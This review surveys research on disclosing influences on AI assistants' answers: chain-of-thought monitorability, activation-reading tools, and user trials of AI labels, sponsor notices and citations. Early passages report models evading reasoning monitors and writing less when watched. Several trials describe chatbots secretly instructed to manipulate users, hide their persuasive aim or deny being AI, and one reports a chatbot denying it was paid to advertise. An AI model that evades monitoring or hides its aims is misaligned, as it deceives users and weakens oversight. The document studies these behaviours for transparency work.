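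According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI separately found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

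These abilities matter because written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, according to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). A current model can probably choose a hotel from a short list without written reasoning, so its reasoning could leave out the sponsor without making the choice harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, although it bases this on two measures it calls imperfect.

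Training can improve self-reports. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of CHIVE's experiments, and the models became much better at saying whether a given edit to the prompt would have changed their answer. They improved even on kinds of prompt they had not trained on, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations. Training them to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. On some behaviours, the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong and misled capable readers (other AI models, in this test).

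The researchers also tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider can't learn. They trained each of two small models on data about itself and the other, and each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. Earlier studies have had conflicting results, and larger models may behave differently. But if the result holds, an operator loses little by using a separate model to explain an answer.

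Another advantage of a separate model is that it need not receive the sponsor's instructions. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked assistants whether they were AI, a question the models were able to answer correctly. Disclosure rates were often high under an ordinary system prompt, but instructions never to admit to being AI could suppress disclosure almost entirely. An operator could presumably use similar instructions to stop an assistant from disclosing a commission.

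### Turning internal activity into text

Another approach is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of what it writes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two tools that translate activations into English. An activation oracle is a modified copy of the model that answers questions about activations, such as what a hidden system prompt contains. A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of the model. One writes a short description of the activations, and the other tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

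These tools have had some success, but they also make mistakes. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that their oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests, such as finding out what secret a model had been trained to keep. However, according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), natural language autoencoders make false claims about the text the model has read, and further training doesn't make them less frequent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle can fail to put particular concepts into words.

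The 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help explain ordinary behaviour. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Giving the agent an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The result held for two studied models and for agents from three companies.

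The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour. If a tool found the concept of a sponsor active while the assistant was naming a hotel, the operator would know that the model had represented the sponsor, but not whether it would have chosen another hotel without that concept active. The logs have the same limitation, since they show what was present but not whether it influenced the answer.

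Activation tools may work better on secrets trained into a model because those secrets show up in the activations as ideas absent from the conversation. A sponsor's line is already in the prompt, so we would expect to find it in the activations. The study also didn't let the agent change the activations and observe the result, which would have been close to running the experiment itself.

### Judging from the text alone

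Someone outside the company may have only the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues tried to work from that when they built DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative tactics and hidden aims during a chat and that reduced the agent's effect on users' beliefs. As Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, report, two of them independently labelled 100 replies and compared their labels with each other's and with those of an AI classifier. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

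kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two people agreed only moderately, with kappas from 0.352 to 0.486. The classifier's agreement with them was barely above chance, with kappas from 0.010 to 0.106. If each rater applied a label to half the replies, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. A kappa of 0.42 would then mean agreeing on 71% of replies, and a kappa of 0.05 on about 53%.

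The researchers abandoned the classifier. Instead, they instructed their manipulative agent to choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. They could do this because they had built the agent, whereas a real sponsor would not supply the plan. The plan also shows what the agent set out to do rather than whether the manipulation worked.

The pilot was small, and a better classifier might agree with people more often, but people's disagreement with each other limits how well any classifier could score against them. Sponsorship is even harder to detect from a single answer, because an assistant might recommend the Harbour Hotel in exactly the same words whether it was the best choice or the sponsor's. Telling the difference would require seeing the assistant's inputs or many of its answers.

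### Who can report what

The operator is best placed to report most influences, but the model's developer is better placed when attribution needs internal data. The costs below are for finding out whether an influence changed the answer, because using a log to report that it was present costs almost nothing.

| Influence | Can anyone report that it was present? | Can anyone report that it changed the answer? | Cost |
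|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's line or other system prompt text | Yes, the operator | Yes, the operator, as an average over many runs | A dollar or two per audit |
| Memory or profile | Yes, the operator | Yes, the operator, by answering again without it | Dozens of runs for a clear effect |
| Retrieved page | Yes, the operator | Fairly well, whoever has the model's probabilities or attention data | From under half a forward pass to 32 or more |
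| Tool result | The operator can report the text, but only the tool's owner knows who paid | Fairly well for the text, as for a retrieved page | As for a retrieved page |
| Planted text | It is in the operator's logs, but often nobody has recognised it | Often, if attribution ranks it first and someone then checks it | As for a retrieved page, plus the check |
| Training habit | Only a developer with the training data can look for its source | Anyone can test for the habit, but its source is rarely certain | Dozens of runs for the habit, up to retraining for the source |
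| Hidden aim, judged from the reply alone | Not reliably | No | Cheap, but close to guessing in the one pilot |

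## Does naming the sponsor or the aim change what users believe and choose?

An operator can tell users only that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated text (an identity label), or it can tell them what it has instructed the assistant to achieve and how (an intent disclosure). In recent experiments, identity labels barely changed how much AI persuaded people, while intent disclosures cut its influence by half or more. Notices about sponsors and conflicts of interest seem closer to intent disclosures, but they have mostly failed.

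### Saying that it is AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o that argued for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. They chose policies on which few people had firm views, so that the messages would change opinions enough for a label to be able to reduce the effect.

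The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but their support rose almost exactly as much as that of people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from −1.73 to 1.96. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The label called the AI an expert, which may have offset some distrust.

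That fieldwork dates from July 2024, but a trial two years later with a live chatbot had much the same result. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence without admitting that it was trying to. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge, had to wait ten seconds before continuing, and then chatted between two banners with the same message.

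Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The researchers had decided in advance that a label effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction would be negligible, and their data ruled out anything larger. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% recalled it, but it told them something they already knew. In every group, 98 or 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

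This explanation fits a chatbot but not the earlier experiment. When Gallegos and colleagues named no author, 39% of readers thought a human had written the message and only 31% thought an AI had. The label must therefore have corrected many people, yet the message was just as persuasive with it. Knowing that a machine wrote an argument for paying student athletes does little to help readers judge whether the argument is good.

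AI labels change what people say about a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author instead of a human. In another study it covers, people thought an adviser was less competent after learning it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. Asking people how persuasive they found a message is evidently a poor substitute for measuring whether it persuaded them.

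### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

A third group in the British trial saw the same card with more information. A highlighted box read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and named the policy the chatbot would argue for. The card also warned that the chatbot had instructions not to admit this, quoted those instructions, and listed the kinds of evidence it would use. The banners repeated that the chatbot was trying to change the user's opinion.

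In this group, support rose by only 6.3 points. Compared with the AI label, the fuller card reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The chatbot can't have caused this by behaving differently, because its server never received data on which card a person had seen. People in this group also wrote slightly more messages than those who had seen no disclosure (3.4 against 3.0), so they didn't cut the conversation short.

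Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the result with the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. In this model, people learn over time how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them. When they recognise such an attempt, they stop treating the message as plain information and consider the speaker's aims and tactics. If this is right, a disclosure should help when it alerts people to an intention they hadn't already recognised, but an identity label doesn't disclose an intention.

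The participants' later answers fit the theory. On seven-point scales, people who had seen the instructions scored 0.71 points higher on awareness that someone had tried to persuade them and 0.49 points higher on mentally arguing back. They found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot colder, though they weren't significantly angrier. They also thought less of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties against it. Because the researchers asked these questions after measuring opinions, the answers can't prove that awareness caused the smaller shift.

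The card also combined the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal them, and the trial can't separate their effects. The instruction to conceal may have alarmed people more than the aim did. If a campaign's chatbot argued its case openly, its card would be much less damning and might reduce persuasion less.

### Flagging tactics during the conversation

Smith and colleagues tested their DISARM interface on 488 Americans who asked an AI agent for advice. The agent had secret instructions to steer each person towards a harmful belief about the topic, for example by nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. For 238 participants, DISARM displayed a notice in the middle of the screen after the agent's third reply, warning that the agent could be manipulative, and then gave a short tutorial. From then on, tags beneath the agent's replies named the kind of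 pressure it was using. Users could open a reply to see the manipulative words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought the target belief was. Their ratings rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without the DISARM interface and by 3.3 points with it. After adjusting for differences between topics, DISARM reduced the rise by 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). This reduction was larger than the one in the British trial, but the agents and topics differed too much for a close comparison.

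The researchers first interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version. They read the tags, which took no effort, but rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic. When the agent's manipulation was already obvious, they had little reason to look at the disclosures, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. For the main trial, the researchers made the agent subtler and tested the notice, tutorial, tags, explanations and running summary together. Any one of these could therefore have produced most of the effect, including the single notice that everyone had to see.

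Few people confronted the agent even after learning about its tactics. Of the 1,927 messages from the DISARM group, 40.5% showed no resistance, 28.4% disputed the substance of the advice, and only 4.6% challenged the agent's motives. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the harmful belief (a correlation of 0.28), but this may be because people who found the advice convincing had less reason to resist it.

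### Labelling sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a more familiar kind of disclosure. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Software had randomly picked a fifth of the books they saw and marked them as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first. Others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three versions had instructions to persuade people to choose a sponsored book.

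| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Detection accuracy is the share of sponsored books among those a person named as promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

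Persuasion nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books, while the chat format and the order of the books had little effect. In the labelled version, the researchers warned people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and they put the word "Sponsored" beside each one. More than half still chose a sponsored book.

The drop of 5.7 points from the unlabelled version was not statistically significant, but the labels may still have had some effect. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The two versions were also tested in separate experiments two weeks apart, which makes a small difference harder to interpret. Even a 12-point drop would have left the rate near 49%, more than twice the search page's rate.

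The detection figure measures whether people perceived any bias or promotional steering, so it doesn't mean that two in three missed the labels. Someone could see a label on a book without thinking that the chatbot's advice about it was biased, and Salvi and colleagues suspect this happened.

Their analysis of the conversations suggests another reason the labels were weak. The chatbot praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, so praise couldn't help explain why only some people chose one. The best predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. These are only correlations, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation. But if they reflect a real effect, much of the influence came from what the chatbot wrote about unlabeled books, and shoppers who ignored the praise for sponsored books would still have been left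 with a poor impression of the others.

Telling the chatbot to conceal its aim made it 20.5 points less persuasive, a much larger drop than the drop with labels. It described sponsored and unsponsored books more evenly, and only 14.6% of people reported noticing any bias. People still chose sponsored books almost twice as often with this chatbot as with the search page.

After choosing, shoppers could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. The share of shoppers who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one with labels. Shoppers apparently cared about something in the full explanation that the labels and the warning had left out.

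### A small "Sponsored" link

Everyone in the labelled group had at least received a warning, but in ordinary use a sponsor label may be the only disclosure. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers. For 58 of the 179 participants, each answer with a recommendation had a "Sponsored" link at the bottom right, which opened an explanation of which products the chatbot had advertised and why. Of these 58 people, 29 neither noticed nor clicked the link, and only four clicked it.

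People preferred to ask the chatbot about the advertising. Roughly 18 participants did so, and several told it to stop. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. An operator could have the software answer such questions from its records, since the model's own account may be wrong.

The label also made people trust the chatbot less. With GPT-4o, participants thought the chatbot with unlabelled ads was more credible than the one with no ads, and some took its product links for references. Each combination of model and disclosure had only about 30 people, so these comparisons are rough. Tang and Shin's article on their research, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), advises users to look for words such as "sponsored" even when they are faint. This is sensible, but half of the participants in their study would have needed to be told to do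 it.

### A bank that profits from the choice

Books are a matter of taste, so no one can easily say whether a shopper chose badly. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice with a right answer. Two funds tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. An investor paid the same amount into one of them in each of six periods, and at the end received

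payout = (x − β)(1 − α) × G

Here x is the amount paid each period, β is the commission on each payment, α is the share of the final value that the provider keeps, and G is a growth factor that depends only on the index. Because G is the same for both funds, the fund with the larger (x − β)(1 − α) pays more however the index performs.

One fund charged a commission of 2 units and kept 9% of the rest, while the other charged 6 units and kept 3%. For someone investing 100 units, the second fund is better because it leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 units, compared with 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 for the first. For someone investing 40 units, the first is better, leaving 34.6 units compared with 33.0. Participants chose how much to invest before seeing the exact fees. Without advice, 63.7% then chose the better fund.

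Other investors consulted a chatbot that had secret instructions to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, so it argued for the better fund about half the time. The researchers introduced it to some people as a neutral AI adviser and to others as their bank's adviser. They told the second group that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund the investor chose. A third group got advice from an amateur human adviser and a similar notice about the adviser's bonus.

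The researchers report how often people chose the better fund, from which we can calculate the shares who followed good and bad advice. The last column shows discrimination, which is how much more often people followed good advice than bad advice.

| Adviser | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 65.6% | 21.6 points |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 64.8% | 25.2 points |
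| Human amateur, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 51.2% | 28.9 points |

The notice about the bank's bonus did not significantly change how often people followed good or bad advice, and the 3.6-point improvement in telling the two apart is well within what chance could produce. The choices of people who had no adviser would have matched good advice 63.7% of the time and bad advice 36.3% of the time, a difference of 27.4 points. Investors with a chatbot were therefore no better at separating good advice from bad than people who had never heard the advice.

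Competence did little to protect investors from a chatbot that argued for the worse fund. The fund with the lower management fee was better for those who put in at least 67 units. These investors found it 87.7% of the time on their own, but only about 48% of the time when a chatbot argued for the other fund.

The notice did not name the fund that would earn the bank its bonus. Investors could have guessed that the bank's chatbot would recommend that fund, but they could have guessed the same when the recommendation was good. The notice therefore gave them no reason to doubt bad advice more than good advice, and it could help only by prompting them to calculate which fund would pay them more. A notice that included both funds' payouts for their own investment would have made that calculation unnecessary.

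### Warnings about biased writing suggestions

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to finish their sentences, always favouring one side. The opinions participants expressed afterwards moved towards that side, and most participants didn't realise that the suggestions were biased.

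Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias in the AI's suggestions, before or after they wrote, did not prevent their attitudes from shifting. The suggestions also influenced people more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves, which can lead them to adopt it. That might also explain why warnings help so little, since people are unlikely to see an argument they have just written as someone else's attempt to persuade them. But Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the suggestions can influence even people who ignore them, so this can't be the full explanation.

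### Why did some disclosures work?

The trials differ in several ways at once, which makes it difficult to tell why only two of these disclosures clearly worked.

| Disclosure | New to people? | What it revealed about the aim | Measured | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label on a message | To many | Nothing | Opinions | None found |
| AI label on a chatbot | No | Nothing | Opinions | Negligible |
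| Chatbot's instructions | Probably | The aim and the method | Opinions | Halved |
| DISARM | Probably | The aim and each tactic | Beliefs | Down 78% |
| Sponsor labels and a warning | Yes | Which books the chatbot would promote | Choices | No clear drop |
| Bank's bonus | Yes | That an interest existed | Choices | None found |
| Warning about writing suggestions | To most | That the suggestions were biased | Opinions | Did not prevent the shift |

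A disclosure presumably has to tell people something new to work, which explains why telling them that a chatbot is AI has no effect. But new information isn't always enough, since disclosing the bank's bonus told investors something they didn't know and still didn't help them.

Seeing the disclosure is also not enough. The AI label in the British trial failed even though it was as hard to miss as the two successful disclosures. Both of those forced people to stop at least once, whereas Tang's small link left looking optional.

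Revealing the aim seems to matter more than naming the sponsor. The two successful disclosures told people which way the AI was pushing them and how. By contrast, investors learned that their bank had an interest but not in which fund, and book buyers knew which books the chatbot was promoting but not that it would criticize the others. Plausibly, people resist an argument better when they know what to look for in it. The wording may also have contributed. DISARM called the agent manipulative, and the British card revealed an instruction to hide something, whereas "Sponsored" is a word shoppers see every day.

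The other plausible explanation is that opinions are easier to protect from persuasion than choices are. Someone who distrusts a political chatbot can leave the opinion slider where it was, but someone who distrusts a shopping chatbot still has to pick a book, and most of what she knows about the books came from that chatbot. Reporting an opinion also has no consequences for participants, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted after such a pointed warning. The failed warnings about writing suggestions count against this explanation because those experiments also measured opinions, but the persuasion there worked in an unusual way.

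The trials can't separate these two explanations, because no one has yet shown a chatbot's full instructions to people who were about to buy something. Adding the British card to the bookshop trial would be a good test. If sponsored choices fell from 61% to 40%, the content of the disclosure would be the more likely reason the labels failed. If they stayed near 55%, operators would need to offer shoppers an independent comparison as well as an explanation.

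### Less persuasion or better judgment?

Even the two successes show only that people moved less in the direction the AI was steering them. Whether that is an improvement depends on what it was steering them toward.

In the DISARM trial, the agent was steering participants toward harmful outcomes, so resisting it was good. But every participant talked to the same manipulative agent, with no honest assistant for comparison. Someone who ignored everything on the screen would have scored very well. The DISARM group rated the agent's advice as less accurate and less helpful, as they should have, but an interface that made people think badly of any assistant would have produced the same ratings.

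The DISARM group showed some sign of wider distrust. Their belief that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind fell further than the other group's, although everyone had learned about the manipulation by then. DISARM could read the agent's own plan. An interface without that access would probably flag some honest replies too, because honest advisers also flatter people and appeal to authority.

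In the bookshop, sponsored books were as good as the others on average, because the software chose them at random from the best matches for each request. A label that brought sponsored choices down to 20% would have removed the chatbot's influence without giving people better books. Before the debriefing, people in the persuasion groups were about as likely as everyone else to keep their book rather than take the dollar. Real sponsors may well sell worse or more expensive products, in which case resisting them would benefit people more.

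The political chatbot is the hardest case to judge because it was instructed to use facts and evidence. If the facts were sound, people who changed their minds may have been right to, and the card halved how much they learned. But the card protected people if the facts were wrong or one-sided, and the size of the opinion shift doesn't show which happened.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view most academic economists hold, under instructions not to deceive them or invent evidence. It was less persuasive when a warning led people to think it was politically biased. On the measures used in the other trials, the warning would count as a successful disclosure, but it left more people with a misconception.

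Some warnings may improve judgment. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, told people making medical decisions how often an AI's recommendations were wrong. Describing the AI's record as a risk of error rather than a rate of accuracy made people less likely to follow its incorrect suggestions. This is an improvement as long as people still follow the correct ones.

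None of the disclosure trials followed people beyond a single session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their card may lose its effect as users get used to it. But people might also learn from experience. A reader who had bought three dull books on a chatbot's advice might start noticing the word "Sponsored", or wondering why the chatbot said so little about the other books.

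## Does showing sources, personal data or reasoning improve users' judgment?

An assistant can also show the pages it consulted, its assumptions about the user, or the reasoning it wrote while working out its answer. Citations make people trust answers more, which is an improvement only if the answers are correct. In an experiment that tested people on both right and wrong answers, links to sources helped them tell the two apart, while explanations mainly made the assistant more convincing.

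### Citations that few people check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, people saw zero, one or five citations. For 87 of them, the researchers used random citations taken from other people's questions, so an answer about the moon could cite a page about mortgages.

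People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Relevant citations increased trust further, but five citations increased it no more than one did. Each citation appeared as a number, and people had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%.

Participants trusted the answers they checked less than the others. Checking may have lowered their trust, but Ding and colleagues think people check when they already have doubts. The data fit both explanations. Looking at the address does seem to have helped people spot random citations. When people had checked an answer's random citations, the answer scored 7.55 on average, no better than the 7.73 for answers without citations.

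Ding and colleagues didn't measure whether the chatbot's answers were right, so their experiment can't show whether the answers deserved the extra trust. A relevant citation may be a good reason to trust an answer, but random citations also raised trust, so at least part of the effect came from the mere appearance of a source.

An assistant can appear to have authority behind its answer without linking to a source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Where users responded to a checkable claim, 31.9% of the assistants' answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the software that counted appeals to authority was often mistaken and the collections had lost some links. After allowing for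 the software's mistakes, Biswas and Lin estimate 10 to 20 appeals to authority for every link.

### Sources compared with explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured both trust and discrimination. Its 308 participants answered hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered each question first and was right half the time. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three clickable links, some with both and some with neither. The explanations gave reasons for believing the answer, but those reasons may have had little to do with how the model reached it.

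From the shares of people who submitted the same answer as Theta, we can calculate discrimination.

| Theta's answer came with | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The negative figures occur because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. The differences between the rows are more informative than the figures themselves.

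Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which improved discrimination between right and wrong answers by 16 points. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the reduction from sources.

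Choosing a design by people's ratings would have favored explanations, which made people more likely to accept Theta's errors. When Theta was wrong, people rated its justification 2.81 out of 7 if it gave only an answer, 3.90 if it added sources and 5.51 if it added an explanation. With sources, people accepted fewer of Theta's errors, but they were also more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong.

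The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which an assistant's users can't always count on. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of four assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, in which detection software classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but users who open a citation to check an assistant's claim may find a page that was also written by AI.

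### How often people open a source

Kim and colleagues also found that participants opened at least one link in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and that 189 of the 308 never opened any. The table combines answers with and without explanations.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta gave no sources | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 points |
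| Sources given, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 points |
| Sources given, at least one opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | +18.7 points |

Those who opened a source were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones and took about twice as long on each question. They may already have been more careful people, since they chose whether to click. They still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the evidence was one click away or already on the screen.

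People also didn't know when to check the sources. They opened them 154 times when Theta was wrong and 164 times when it was right. Links let people check an answer, but don't indicate which answers need checking.

In ordinary use, people click on cited sources far less. Chapekis and Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, 58% of whom saw at least one of Google's AI summaries. They very rarely clicked on the sources a summary cited. *User First Intelligence* reports that, in that analysis, they did so on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. A user-experience study covered in The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* found higher rates, 7.4% on desktop and 19% on phones. The two studies may have counted clicks differently, and people in a usability test may be more curious than usual.

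The low click rate limits how many errors source links can help people catch. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source accepted about 13 fewer wrong answers in every hundred than those who ignored the links. If clicking caused the whole difference, it would prevent about three acceptances per hundred wrong answers when a quarter of people clicked, but only about one per 800 wrong answers when 1% did.

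Summaries also reduce clicks on ordinary search results, which are another way to check an answer. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed Google's AI Overviews for a random group. On searches that triggered an overview, this group clicked 0.61 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.38 for people who saw the overviews. Those who saw overviews were no more satisfied with their searches. Agarwal and Sen report in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* that visits to websites lasted about as long in both groups, so people who saw overviews didn't make up for fewer clicks by reading more closely. The trial didn't test whether people ended up with worse information.

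### Pointing out what is wrong with an answer

An assistant could describe an answer's weaknesses beside it, which would save people the click. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people two answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. Software had built the better answer from relevant passages, and the weaker one either from passages that covered only part of the topic or from only what the model had learned in training. People then saw the same pair again with truthful notes, for example that the weaker answer had no traceable origin.

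People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. Slightly more people chose the better answer when the notes linked each statement to its source, or disclosed that no source existed, than when they listed supporting passages or pointed out missing topics.

This is a large improvement, but only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. They also saw the same pair twice with only the notes changed, which gave them an obvious reason to change their minds. The software could write accurate notes because the researchers had made one answer worse on purpose, whereas an ordinary assistant would first have to detect that its answer was weak.

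Even with the notes, people failed to choose the better answer in 135 comparisons. Some preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others thought sources were irrelevant to questions of taste, such as which Marvel film is best. Much of what sponsors would pay an assistant to recommend, such as hotels and headphones, is also partly a matter of taste.

### What the assistant assumes about its user

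People can check an assistant's guesses about their age or gender at a glance, whereas checking a source takes effort. TalkTuner, a prototype presented in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), has a panel beside the chat that shows the chatbot's most likely guess about each characteristic of the user, with its confidence from 0 to 100%. If the chatbot mistakes a man for a woman, he can click an arrow to set its confidence that he is male to 100%. The chatbot then answers again on that basis, and the panel alerts him to the change.

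This control also lets people test whether a guess about them affects the answer. In the flight experiments, models recommended the sponsored flight more often to travellers who seemed privileged. With a similar control for wealth, a traveller could choose a lower setting, repeat the same request and see whether the recommended airline changed. Repeating the test several times would help, because one changed answer could be due to chance.

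Memory is harder to judge because an assistant can accumulate so much of it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The AI remembered summaries of earlier conversations for one group, had a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and had no personal information for the third. On the last day, everyone received AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household item, some of which were impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ideas.

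People whose AI had a memory accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions on average than the group without personalisation, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval is about −0.27 to 0.51). They also accepted 0.48 more plausible suggestions, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis without a correction for multiple comparisons. Both estimates are imprecise, so they are only weak evidence that memory slightly improved people's judgment. The task also had little to do with anything the AI had learned about them, so we can't infer from it how people would treat a hotel recommendation based on their past trips.

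The AI's memory seemed to affect how much people revealed. Personal information in their messages increased over the five days in every group, and it increased faster when the AI had a memory. Yet people in that group reported disclosing about as much as the others did. If they didn't notice the difference, showing them what the AI had stored might have helped them decide what to share next.

A list of memories can still leave out an important influence on an answer. After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups said they were less likely to follow the AI's advice than people in the third group. The AI with a memory had nothing stored yet, so a memory display would have been empty. Akbulut and colleagues think the system prompt may have caused this difference, as it included instructions for both personalised models on how to tailor their replies.

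### Visible reasoning

Many assistants show some of the reasoning they write before answering. This text may omit what influenced the answer, and it may also persuade people in the same way an explanation does. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues found similar results with Theta.

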